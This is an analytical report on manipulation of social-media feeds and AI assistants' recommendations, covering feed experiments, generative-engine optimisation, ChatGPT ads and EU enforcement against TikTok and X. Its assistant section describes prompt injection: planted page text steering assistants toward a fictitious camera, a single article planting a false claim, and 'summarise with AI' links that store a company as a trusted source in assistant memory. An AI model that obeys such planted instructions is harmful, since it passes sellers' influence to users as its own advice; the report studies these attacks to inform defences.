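*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest such experiments, which took place at Meta during the 2020 American election. They included 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users and lasted three months. People with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the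 other party did not change significantly.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 active American users to either X's chronological feed or its algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration. Their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine also shifted. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

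The researchers trace this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was switched off. This may also help explain the results at Meta, where the experiment only switched the algorithm off. If Facebook's feed had changed people's attitudes years earlier, three months without it might not have changed them back.

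The 4.7% figure describes which issues people consider important, not how they vote, and the experiment found no significant change in which party people identified with. The blog post *Notable links* (2026) nonetheless says 4.7% is more than enough to swing an election.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms either up or down. This shifted the volunteers' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The extension worked without X's cooperation, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

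### Why influence is not yet manipulation

These experiments show that the order of a feed can influence people. Whether a feed manipulates them depends on how it influences them. A user may become more worried about crime because the algorithm showed her a well-argued article, and she would have reacted the same way if a friend had sent it. A chronological feed also influences people, mostly in favour of whoever posts most often.

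Evidence that a feed works against what its users want would come closer to showing manipulation. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm amplified angry, hostile political tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The study of values on X points the same way. But both findings also fit a system that wrongly counts replies as approval, as Bier's account suggests. Such a system serves its users badly, but it need not be exploiting a weakness in their judgement for anyone's benefit.

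The experiments also do not isolate the effect of personalisation. When someone switches to X's algorithmic feed, strangers' posts appear, popular posts rise and the order reflects predictions about that user. The conservative shift could come from content that the algorithm shows to nearly everybody. To isolate personalisation, researchers would need a third group whose feed draws on the same posts but ranks them by the average user's predicted reactions. If this group's opinions shifted as much as those of the group with personalised ranking, the personalised ranking would not be the cause.

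### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Users can also influence a recommender by acting together, without fake accounts or access to the company's code. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner study fans who try to promote a little-known artist by each adding one of the artist's songs to their existing playlists. The researchers tested this on a transformer-based model that the music service Deezer had made public. The model learns from playlists which songs tend to follow others, and uses this to suggest the next song.

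Where the fans put the song matters a great deal. If 50 of them place it straight after a hit that appears 10,000 times in other people's playlists, it follows that hit in about 0.5% of cases. If they place it after an obscure track that appears in only 50 other playlists, it follows that track half the time, so the model learns a strong link and suggests the song to anyone whose playlist leads to that track. By choosing positions well, groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data (fewer than 100 playlists in a million) got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often.

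This is much stronger, at least in relative terms, than the attacks with fake profiles by Mao and colleagues, although the two measures aren't comparable. It also required no disclosure beyond a rough idea of which songs are rare, so keeping the code secret would not have prevented it.

The accounts would also be hard to catch with a fake-profile detector, because they belong to real people with real playlists. It is also less clear that a platform should want to stop the fans, since they really do like the song and recommendations of other songs stayed largely intact. A record label that paid people to do the same thing would be manipulating the system, yet the data might look identical. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner worked with recorded playlists, so they couldn't observe whether listeners would skip the song. On a live service, skips might soon undo the gain.

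### What outsiders cannot observe

If a group of fans did this on a real music service, an outsider would see only a song becoming more popular. Researchers know only of attacks that somebody noticed or admitted. If they learn of fewer attacks after a platform introduces a defence, the defence may have worked, or the attackers may have become better at hiding.

There is also no version of X with the same users and unpublished code to compare against. Within a few months in 2026, X published its weights, raised the reply weight for friends and introduced labels for bait, so any of these could explain a change in what creators post. The company could run a fairer test by telling a random half of creators about a real change in one weight and comparing their posts with those of the other half. Outsiders can't run this test once the code is public.

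Research inside a platform depends on what the company permits and reports. The experiments at Meta gave researchers access they could not have had otherwise. However, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. This reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which still had the algorithmic feed, and made the ordinary algorithm look better than it may have been.

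Browser extensions avoid this dependence, but they usually record what volunteers see on a computer and miss what they see in the phone app. They also can't show when the company has changed its model. In October 2026 Musk announced two new models, one to predict how long people will look at a post and another to find posts that they read to the end. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, X did not disclose how much these models count compared with likes, replies and other signals. Researchers who had started recording feeds in September would have data from before and after the change, but they wouldn't know how much of any difference it caused.

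## Case reports from AI assistants that recommend

A feed arranges posts that other people wrote, but an AI assistant writes the recommendation itself. Someone who asks ChatGPT for running shoes gets a few paragraphs that name some products and perhaps link to some pages. She doesn't see the pages ChatGPT left out, or any stored information about her that affected the answer.

### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

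*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of how sources come to appear in AI assistants' answers. The assistant first decides whether to search the web. If it does, software retrieves pages, ranks them and passes the highest-ranked ones to a language model, which writes the answer and adds citations. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores facts about the user across conversations.

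A page has to get through every step, so

chance of citation = chance of a web search × chance that the search retrieves the page × chance that the answer cites a retrieved page

Suppose an assistant searches the web for half of all questions about running shoes. It retrieves a small shop's page in 20% of those searches and cites the page in 30% of the answers for which it was retrieved. The page is then cited in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% of answers. Whether the assistant searches at all can matter a lot. In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of runs.

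Outsiders can supply text at several points.

| Where outside text enters | Who can supply it | How long it can affect recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved web page | Its owner, or anyone who can post a comment or review there | As long as searches retrieve the page |
| A document or link that the user opens | Whoever made it | One conversation, unless the assistant stores it |
| The assistant's memory | The user, or an outsider whose text passes for the user's | Until someone deletes it |
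| An ad beside the answer | A paying advertiser | As long as the campaign runs |

The language model receives both its instructions and the retrieved pages as text, so it can treat a sentence on a page as if it were a command. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

### Raising a page's visibility

Sellers have a reason to work on their pages. In one reviewed study, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of 112 start-ups' products when asked about them by name, but suggested them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions.

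Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) began the research on visibility in generated answers. They gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of the five pages. They then measured each page's share of the answer, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. The experiment tested only the last step, writing the answer, because the model had already received the page. Marketers often present the result more broadly, as a promise of higher rankings in ChatGPT.

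In the shoe shop example, a 40% gain at the last step would raise the chance of success there from 30% to 42%, and the page would appear in 4.2% of answers instead of 3%. If the rewriting also lowered the chance of retrieval from 20% to 14%, the page would appear in only 2.9%. Kim and colleagues (2026) found a loss of this kind when they tested the whole process with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited.

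Simple rewriting methods have also failed to carry over to other subjects. Puerto and colleagues (2025) tested 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area, and only 3 significantly improved visibility. Unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests, one or two of those could be due to chance. In the largest recent experiment, with 252,000 trials on six language models, a page's relevance to the question and its position among the retrieved pages mattered most. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting changes had little effect.

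Newer methods learn what a particular model tends to cite. *Think Before Writing* (2026) adjusts general features of a page instead of single phrases, and *From Experience to Skill* (2026) compares a learned method with nine of the older recipes on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Martinez finds that such methods sometimes produce substantial gains, but researchers have generally tested them on a fixed set of candidate pages. *From Experience to Skill* also uses a language model to score visibility, and that model may reward features of a text that human readers would ignore.

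Dishonest methods can also work. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) planted text that steered commercial assistants towards a fictitious camera, and the share of answers recommending it rose from 34.0% to 59.4%, though the companies have since changed their products. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that such attacks raised a page's visibility but always made the assistant's answers worse, while its own rewriting method raised visibility without lowering answer quality. But in the test of the whole process, applying that method to the body text alone could reduce a page's visibility.

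Martinez proposes judging a rewritten page by whether its facts are still true, its evidence is genuine, its commercial purpose is open and it contains no hidden instructions. Adding correct prices to a shop's page passes these tests and makes the page more useful, while inventing a statistic is gaming the assistant, even though both changes may raise visibility for the same reason.

As in the shop with a limited number of places, sellers can cancel out each other's efforts. Puerto and colleagues found that the gains from a method shrank as more sellers adopted it.

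It is even less clear whether visibility brings customers. On one website, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some pages, but visits to the other pages also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. A controlled analysis estimated that the optimisation increased visits 1.82-fold (95% interval 1.31 to 2.54), but a stricter check could not rule out chance (P = 0.16).

### The hot-dog champion

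In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single article can be enough to plant a claim in chatbots' answers. He published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. According to a summary by the chatbot Grok, which a reader posted under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, he had invented the championship he claimed to have won, and ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim within about a day.

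According to Futurism, Anthropic's assistant Claude didn't repeat it. The other assistants sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, which seemed to help.

Germain had chosen an easy target. Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so his page was the most relevant one a search could find, and no honest pages competed with it. An assistant asked about running shoes would find thousands of honest pages, but a small company's niche may be closer to the hot-dog case. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, told the BBC that a firm could publish a list of the year's best waterproof shoes, put its own brand first, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite the list.

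The assistants' answers soon changed. Gizmodo reports that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, now replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When pressed, it mentioned a case of misinformation, attributed to a "recent study", but did not link to Germain's article or his BBC report. ChatGPT also seemed to have stopped repeating the claim. These changes may have come from a correction for this one question, better filtering, or news coverage that searches could now retrieve. Only a test with new invented claims could show whether the assistants had become harder to manipulate.

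### What citations tell users and sellers

A citation would have let a sceptical user see that the claim's only source was Germain. Without one, she would have had to search for the claim herself.

She would have had to judge the source as well as click the link, since his article fully supported what the assistants wrote. Citations often don't fully support the text they accompany. An early audit of four search assistants, which Martinez summarises, found that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and that only 51.5% of sentences had full support. In a 2026 study of Google's AI Overviews, about 11% of 98,020 separate claims lacked sufficient support. The two studies counted different things, so the figures don't show how much assistants have improved.

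Sellers can use the same links. A shoe company can ask an assistant the questions its customers are likely to ask, note which pages the answers cite, and write similar pages. It can also try to get mentioned on the cited pages by sending shoes to a reviewer or commenting under a false name. Ordinary search results would not give the company the same list. In one audit, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first ten ordinary results.

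The list soon goes out of date, however, so a seller who copies the cited pages may be copying ones that are no longer cited a few days later. When researchers compared AI Overviews two months apart, only 18% of the cited pages overlapped, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Another audit repeated the same questions from day to day and found that 34% to 42% of the distinct sources cited in two answers appeared in both, which is five or six shared sources if each answer cites ten.

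No study in the review compares sellers' behaviour with and without visible citations, so it is uncertain how much the links help sellers. Hiding the links would probably hurt users more than sellers. Sellers could still test changes to a page by asking the assistant the same question many times and seeing which products it names, but few shoppers would do that to check one answer.

### Instructions planted in memory

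An assistant's memory is a form of personalisation. If the assistant has stored that Hanna runs a small bakery and prefers short answers, she doesn't have to repeat this each time she asks for advice. Microsoft (2026) found that companies had begun to use such memories for promotion.

The companies put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some links arrived by email.

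Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools had made the method easy to adopt.

One insertion can have a lasting effect because the assistant stores it as if it were the user's own wish. Suppose Hanna asks about bakery software in 40 conversations a year. If a seller's page appears in one search in 20, it can influence about two of those conversations. If the assistant has stored the seller as a trusted source and checks its memory each time, the seller can influence all 40, even after the original page has disappeared. The answers don't have to cite the page, so checking the citations may not reveal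 the problem.

Under Yan and Van Roy's bound, fake ratings matter less on average as a user rates more items. A stored instruction doesn't lose influence in this way, so Hanna can use her assistant sensibly for years without weakening the instruction.

However, a poisoned memory affects only the person who clicked, while a fake profile can change what many people see. Hanna can also follow Microsoft's advice to check her stored memories and delete any she doesn't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the assistant may give a plausible reason without mentioning the memory. An assistant could protect her better by asking for confirmation before it stores anything from a link or web page. This would take her only a few seconds and keep nearly all the benefits of personalisation, although people who confirm everything without reading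 would gain little.

The evidence shows that dozens of companies tried this, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft illustrates the method with a fictional website that ends up among an assistant's trusted sources. It also gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many memories changed, or whether anyone got different recommendations or bought anything as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

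The 50 prompts also don't show how common the practice is. The search covered email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites, and Microsoft gives no total number of links for comparison. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has an interest in publicising such threats. Researchers could measure the effect directly by setting up pairs of identical accounts, planting an instruction in one account of each pair, and asking both the same questions over several months.

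### Paid recommendations

Companies can also pay to appear next to an answer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since expanded to many other countries. Snyder writes in *Advertising in AI Chatbots* that OpenAI's largest competitors presented themselves as free of ads.

Adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and cheap Go plan may see ads, while those on the more expensive plans don't. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that labelled ads appear below the answer, and that the company is also testing ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

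Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how a language model helps choose the ads in ChatGPT. The model reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might want to buy. The system then retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best. For example, if someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, the model may search for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two. The system can also show no ad.

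Even with personalisation switched off, the system chooses ads using the current conversation and general details such as location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. If a planted instruction gets into the memory, it might influence the choice of ads as well as the answers, though nobody appears to have reported a case.

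Advertisers can also upload customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches these to ChatGPT accounts, as Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports from tests by the news site 404 Media. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before advertisers can target it, and that advertisers can't see who matched. They can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. OpenAI's help page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but doesn't explain these lists to users.

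Two OpenAI executives have described the value of personal data differently. Samantha Jacobson said in October that knowing who a person is matters less than knowing what they want at that moment, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that a few weeks earlier, her colleague Colleen Coulter praised the uploaded lists for adding "an entirely new layer of relevance". Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Search Engine Journal's *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* found very little data on how well such lists perform in ChatGPT.

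### Keeping ads out of the answers

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that conversations stay private from advertisers, and that users keep control over their data. The ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not the queries the model wrote. This protects users' privacy and also makes it harder for advertisers to learn which conversations lead to their ads.

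The promise of separation means that ads are not supposed to affect the answer. The answer can still affect which ads appear, because it is part of the conversation the system uses to select them. The promise also doesn't cover sellers who change their web pages to get into the answer. A user who reads that ads don't influence answers may wrongly conclude that sellers can't influence them at all.

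In February, OpenAI said that ads in ChatGPT would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By August, it allowed some health and finance companies to advertise and had changed its ad rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. OpenAI's help page still rules out ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

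In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking on an ad, a user can chat with an agent that represents the advertiser and draws on information the advertiser chooses, such as a product catalogue. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) notes that OpenAI labels these chats and keeps them separate from the user's original conversation.

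The format matters because labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence in the e-book trial. People who open a Sponsored Agent have at least chosen to talk to a seller. But they have just been using an assistant presented as independent in the same app, and some may carry their trust in it over to the seller's agent.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. These are the company's own figures, and users may also fail to dismiss an ad because they haven't noticed it.

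Outsiders could test whether ads influence answers by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and comparing the change with that for similar brands that don't advertise. Answers vary so much from run to run that the testers would need about 1,400 answers from before the campaign and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% of answers. The testers would also have to check whether the brand had rewritten its website in the meantime.

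## Regulators' findings and disclosure law

Outsiders who study a feed or an assistant mostly have to rely on what appears on the screen, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can demand a company's internal documents. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 6 November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of breaking this law through the recommender behind its "For You" feed.

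### What the Commission alleges about TikTok

The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission's summary of its case. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

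*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case rests on two duties in the DSA. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess such risks diligently, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission alleges that TikTok did neither. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the Commission sees two weaknesses in TikTok's safeguards. TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, and pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want to see less of.

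At a briefing reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. Working with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, they had analysed around 20,000 videos, and they had also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

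The Commission's published account includes no figure for how many more dieting videos people see after lingering on one, or how many people this affects. The claim about mental health is even harder to check, because people who already feel bad about their bodies may watch more dieting videos. Even a strong link between watching these videos and feeling bad wouldn't show that the feed made people feel worse.

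TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin mentions an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If the company chose that group at random, comparing it with other users would show how well the changes worked.

TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026).

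The findings are preliminary. The Commission has set out its accusations but hasn't yet decided the case. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its views, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A case can also end without a fine, as in December 2025, when TikTok settled an earlier dispute over advertising transparency by making binding commitments (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026).

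In February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The findings concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

Even if the Commission proves everything it alleges, it will have shown that TikTok managed a risk badly, which is less than showing that it manipulated users. The point about the "not interested" button comes closest to manipulation, because Schelenz and colleagues count influence that works against users' expressed goals as a possible sign of it, and pressing the button expresses a goal.

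### The proposed redesign

The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. These are examples, so TikTok could propose other changes.

An invented example shows what is at stake in the choice. Iris tends to watch dieting videos for 25 seconds and pasta recipes for 12. Her feed scores each video as

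score = 0.1 × predicted seconds of viewing − w × predicted chance of "not interested"

Before she uses the button, the model estimates a 10% chance that she will press it for a dieting video and a 2% chance for a recipe. After she has pressed it on several dieting videos, the estimate for a dieting video rises to 25%.

| Rule | Dieting video, before | Recipe, before | Dieting video, after | Recipe, after |
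|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 5 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| w = 10 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| w = 5, viewing time removed | −0.50 | −0.10 | −1.25 | −0.10 |

With a weight of 5, Iris still gets the dieting video first after pressing the button. Doubling the weight to 10 makes the button work, and the platform can still use viewing time to find recipes she likes. If the only problem were that viewing time overrides people's choices, TikTok could fix it without discarding viewing time as a signal.

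But doubling the button's weight does nothing for people who never press it. A user may watch dieting videos compulsively, feel worse afterwards and not think to look for a control. Removing viewing time as a signal would help her, because the system would no longer treat her lingering as a request for more.

Neither change helps a person with an eating disorder who explicitly asks for dieting videos. To protect her, the platform would have to limit how many similar videos appear in a row, even if she asks for more. That limit would give her less control, and it would equally restrict a marathon runner who wants only training videos.

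Dropping viewing time would also leave the recommender with far less information. People react explicitly to perhaps one recommended post in a hundred, but every video they see produces a viewing time. The shop that relied on Yan and Van Roy's bound needed 21 ratings from each new user if a tenth of the profiles were fake. At one reaction per hundred videos, a new user would have to see 2,100 videos to provide that many, which takes about six days at an hour of TikTok a day. If half the profiles are fake, it takes about six weeks. TikTok's recommender may not meet the conditions of the theorem, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, dropping viewing time to protect users from manipulation could leave newcomers exposed to manipulation of the system for longer.

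### Are stated preferences easier to fake?

Nobody appears to have compared how easily manipulators can fake stated preferences and viewing time on a video platform, so the answer here is an inference from how the signals work.

A single stated preference, such as a like, probably takes less time to fake than a viewing. An account that plays 30-second videos to the end can record 120 viewings an hour. If it only has to press "like", it could do so every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. The real gap may be smaller, because the platform can cap likes per hour and manipulators can run many accounts at once or send false viewing times.

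Whose feed a signal affects matters more. If Iris chooses "fewer dieting videos" and the platform applies each user's choice only to that user's feed, a thousand fake accounts that choose "more dieting videos" will change only their own feeds. Platforms usually use a person's viewing time in predictions for other people as well. If a platform replaced viewing time with likes and pooled them in the same way, manipulators would have a signal that takes less effort to fake and affects other people's feeds just as widely.

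This suggests that platforms should use a person's stated topic preferences to decide what kinds of videos that person sees, but not to predict what other people want. A platform would still need some signal pooled across users to choose, for example, among thousands of pasta recipes, and manipulators would focus on that signal.

Honest creators would adapt too. They stretch videos when platforms reward viewing time and ask for likes when platforms reward likes. Viewers can easily recognise a request for likes, but someone who has waited 40 seconds for the end of a story may not notice that the creator delayed it on purpose.

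### Different information for different people

The DSA addresses the conflict between openness and gaming through tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of information.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. TikTok can comply by explaining that viewing time counts for more than likes, without disclosing the weight of either. The article applies to all but small platforms. It has no exception for information that might help manipulators, but it requires so little detail that platforms may seldom need one.

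Article 40 lets regulators ask for much more, including an explanation of how a recommender is designed and tested. It also gives vetted researchers access to internal data if they are studying risks to society in the EU. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

A platform has 15 days to object to a researcher's request for data if granting it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose another way of providing the data, and the national regulator then decides. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether X's rule against fast replies wrongly catches newcomers, and asks for the secret cut-off. X could instead offer anonymised records of the replies the rule caught, which might answer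 her question without telling spammers how long to wait.

It is less clear whether the exception covers ordinary gaming of the ranking. A creator who learns that the ranking gives a large weight to copied links can use this to gain reach, but that is hardly a security vulnerability.

| Who receives it | What they receive | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Main parameters and why they matter (DSA, Article 27) | Little detail required |
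| Sellers and website owners | Main ranking parameters (Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5) | Exception for information that enables manipulation |
| The public | Risk assessments and audit reports (DSA, Article 42) | Platforms may remove passages that would create serious vulnerabilities |
| Vetted researchers | Internal data (DSA, Article 40) | Vetting, and objections on security grounds |
| Regulators | Internal data and explanations of the algorithm (DSA, Article 40) | Official confidentiality |

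The TikTok case offers some evidence that regulators can investigate what a recommender does to people without anyone publishing its code. One official told reporters that the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm because they had enough information without it.

The Commission also keeps its specific testing methods secret. Officials told reporters that they couldn't reveal them because platforms might game the tests. Volkswagen gamed official emissions tests with software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested and cut pollution only during the test. Similarly, a platform that knew how the Commission's test accounts behaved could diversify the feeds of those accounts alone. But the secrecy stops independent researchers from checking whether the accounts behave like real teenagers.

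### The exception for manipulation

Regulation 2019/1150, an older law often called the platform-to-business regulation, most directly addresses the fear that disclosure will help people game rankings. Article 5 requires online marketplaces and search engines to tell sellers and website owners the main parameters that determine their ranking, and why these matter more than others. Under Article 5(6), they need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

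The exception for algorithms is absolute, so a marketplace never has to publish its code or formula. The test for withholding other information is demanding. The company must have more than a suspicion that sellers would exploit the disclosure, and the manipulation must harm consumers, not just the company's profits.

Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers by delivery time, returns and the wording of their product titles, and uses a filter to demote any title that repeats a search term more than four times. The marketplace could reasonably tell sellers that delivery time matters most, since this encourages faster delivery. It could also reasonably withhold the limit of four, since spammers who knew it would repeat the term exactly four times.

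Many cases are harder to judge because, in the economic models, publishing a rule can either increase or reduce errors. A marketplace that has never published its parameters can't easily show how sellers would use them, and a seller who challenges the decision not to publish can't see what the marketplace is withholding.

The regulation was still in force in early November 2026, but the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would repeal it (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states' governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only once Parliament has a position too (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). A vote on one committee's draft opinion is scheduled for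 10 November (MediaLaws, *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker*).

Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, relies on the P2B Regulation for its definitions of services such as search engines. Göhsl argues that legislators would have to renegotiate that act before repealing the regulation.

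Repeal would remove both the duty to explain rankings and the exception to it, so search engines wouldn't have to disclose more than before. Sellers on marketplaces could still read the main parameters that Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to disclose. Website owners would be worse off, because Article 27 doesn't mention search engines.

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus leaves Articles 27, 38 and 40 of the DSA unchanged. The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would go further than these articles by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

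### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

This option protects people from a feed tuned to their weaknesses, but not necessarily from fake popularity. A manipulator who buys enough views to get a video into a general list of popular videos reaches everyone who uses that list, including people whose history would have kept it out of a personalised feed. A chronological feed of followed accounts avoids this problem.

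The platforms have published little about how many people choose non-personalised feeds. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because people may prefer personalised feeds, may not know about the alternative, or may have tried it and found that the app switched them back. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched people back to personalised feeds when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice.

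Platforms have a commercial reason to make a chronological feed inconvenient to choose, because it sharply reduced the time people spent on the apps in experiments at Meta. To measure which feed people prefer, a regulator could require a platform to offer a random group of users the chronological and personalised feeds with equally prominent buttons, remember their choice, and report how many still used each feed after three months.

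### The fine on X and access for researchers

The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. It gave three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which could deceive users.
- Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, such as who had paid for an ad, and was slow to use.
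- It obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by forbidding them to collect the data automatically.

None of these three problems concerned X's ranking rule, so publishing its ranking code could not have fixed them. All three made manipulation harder to detect, because an impostor could buy a mark of authenticity and outsiders had trouble finding out who was paying for influence or which accounts acted together.

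The fine came about 17 months after the Commission published its preliminary findings on these points in July 2024, but one case is not enough to predict what will happen to TikTok. The Commission's separate investigation of X's recommender has taken longer, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover the new Grok-based system.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta, like X, gave researchers inadequate access to data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. In the article, Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomed the findings but warned that they would help only if final decisions followed.

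These disputes are about publicly visible platform data, such as public posts. Vetted researchers could first apply for internal data under the DSA's detailed procedure on 29 October 2025, 20 months after the law took full effect. It is too early to tell whether this access will reveal much about manipulation. A useful early measure would be how often platforms object on security grounds and how often regulators accept the platforms' proposed alternatives.

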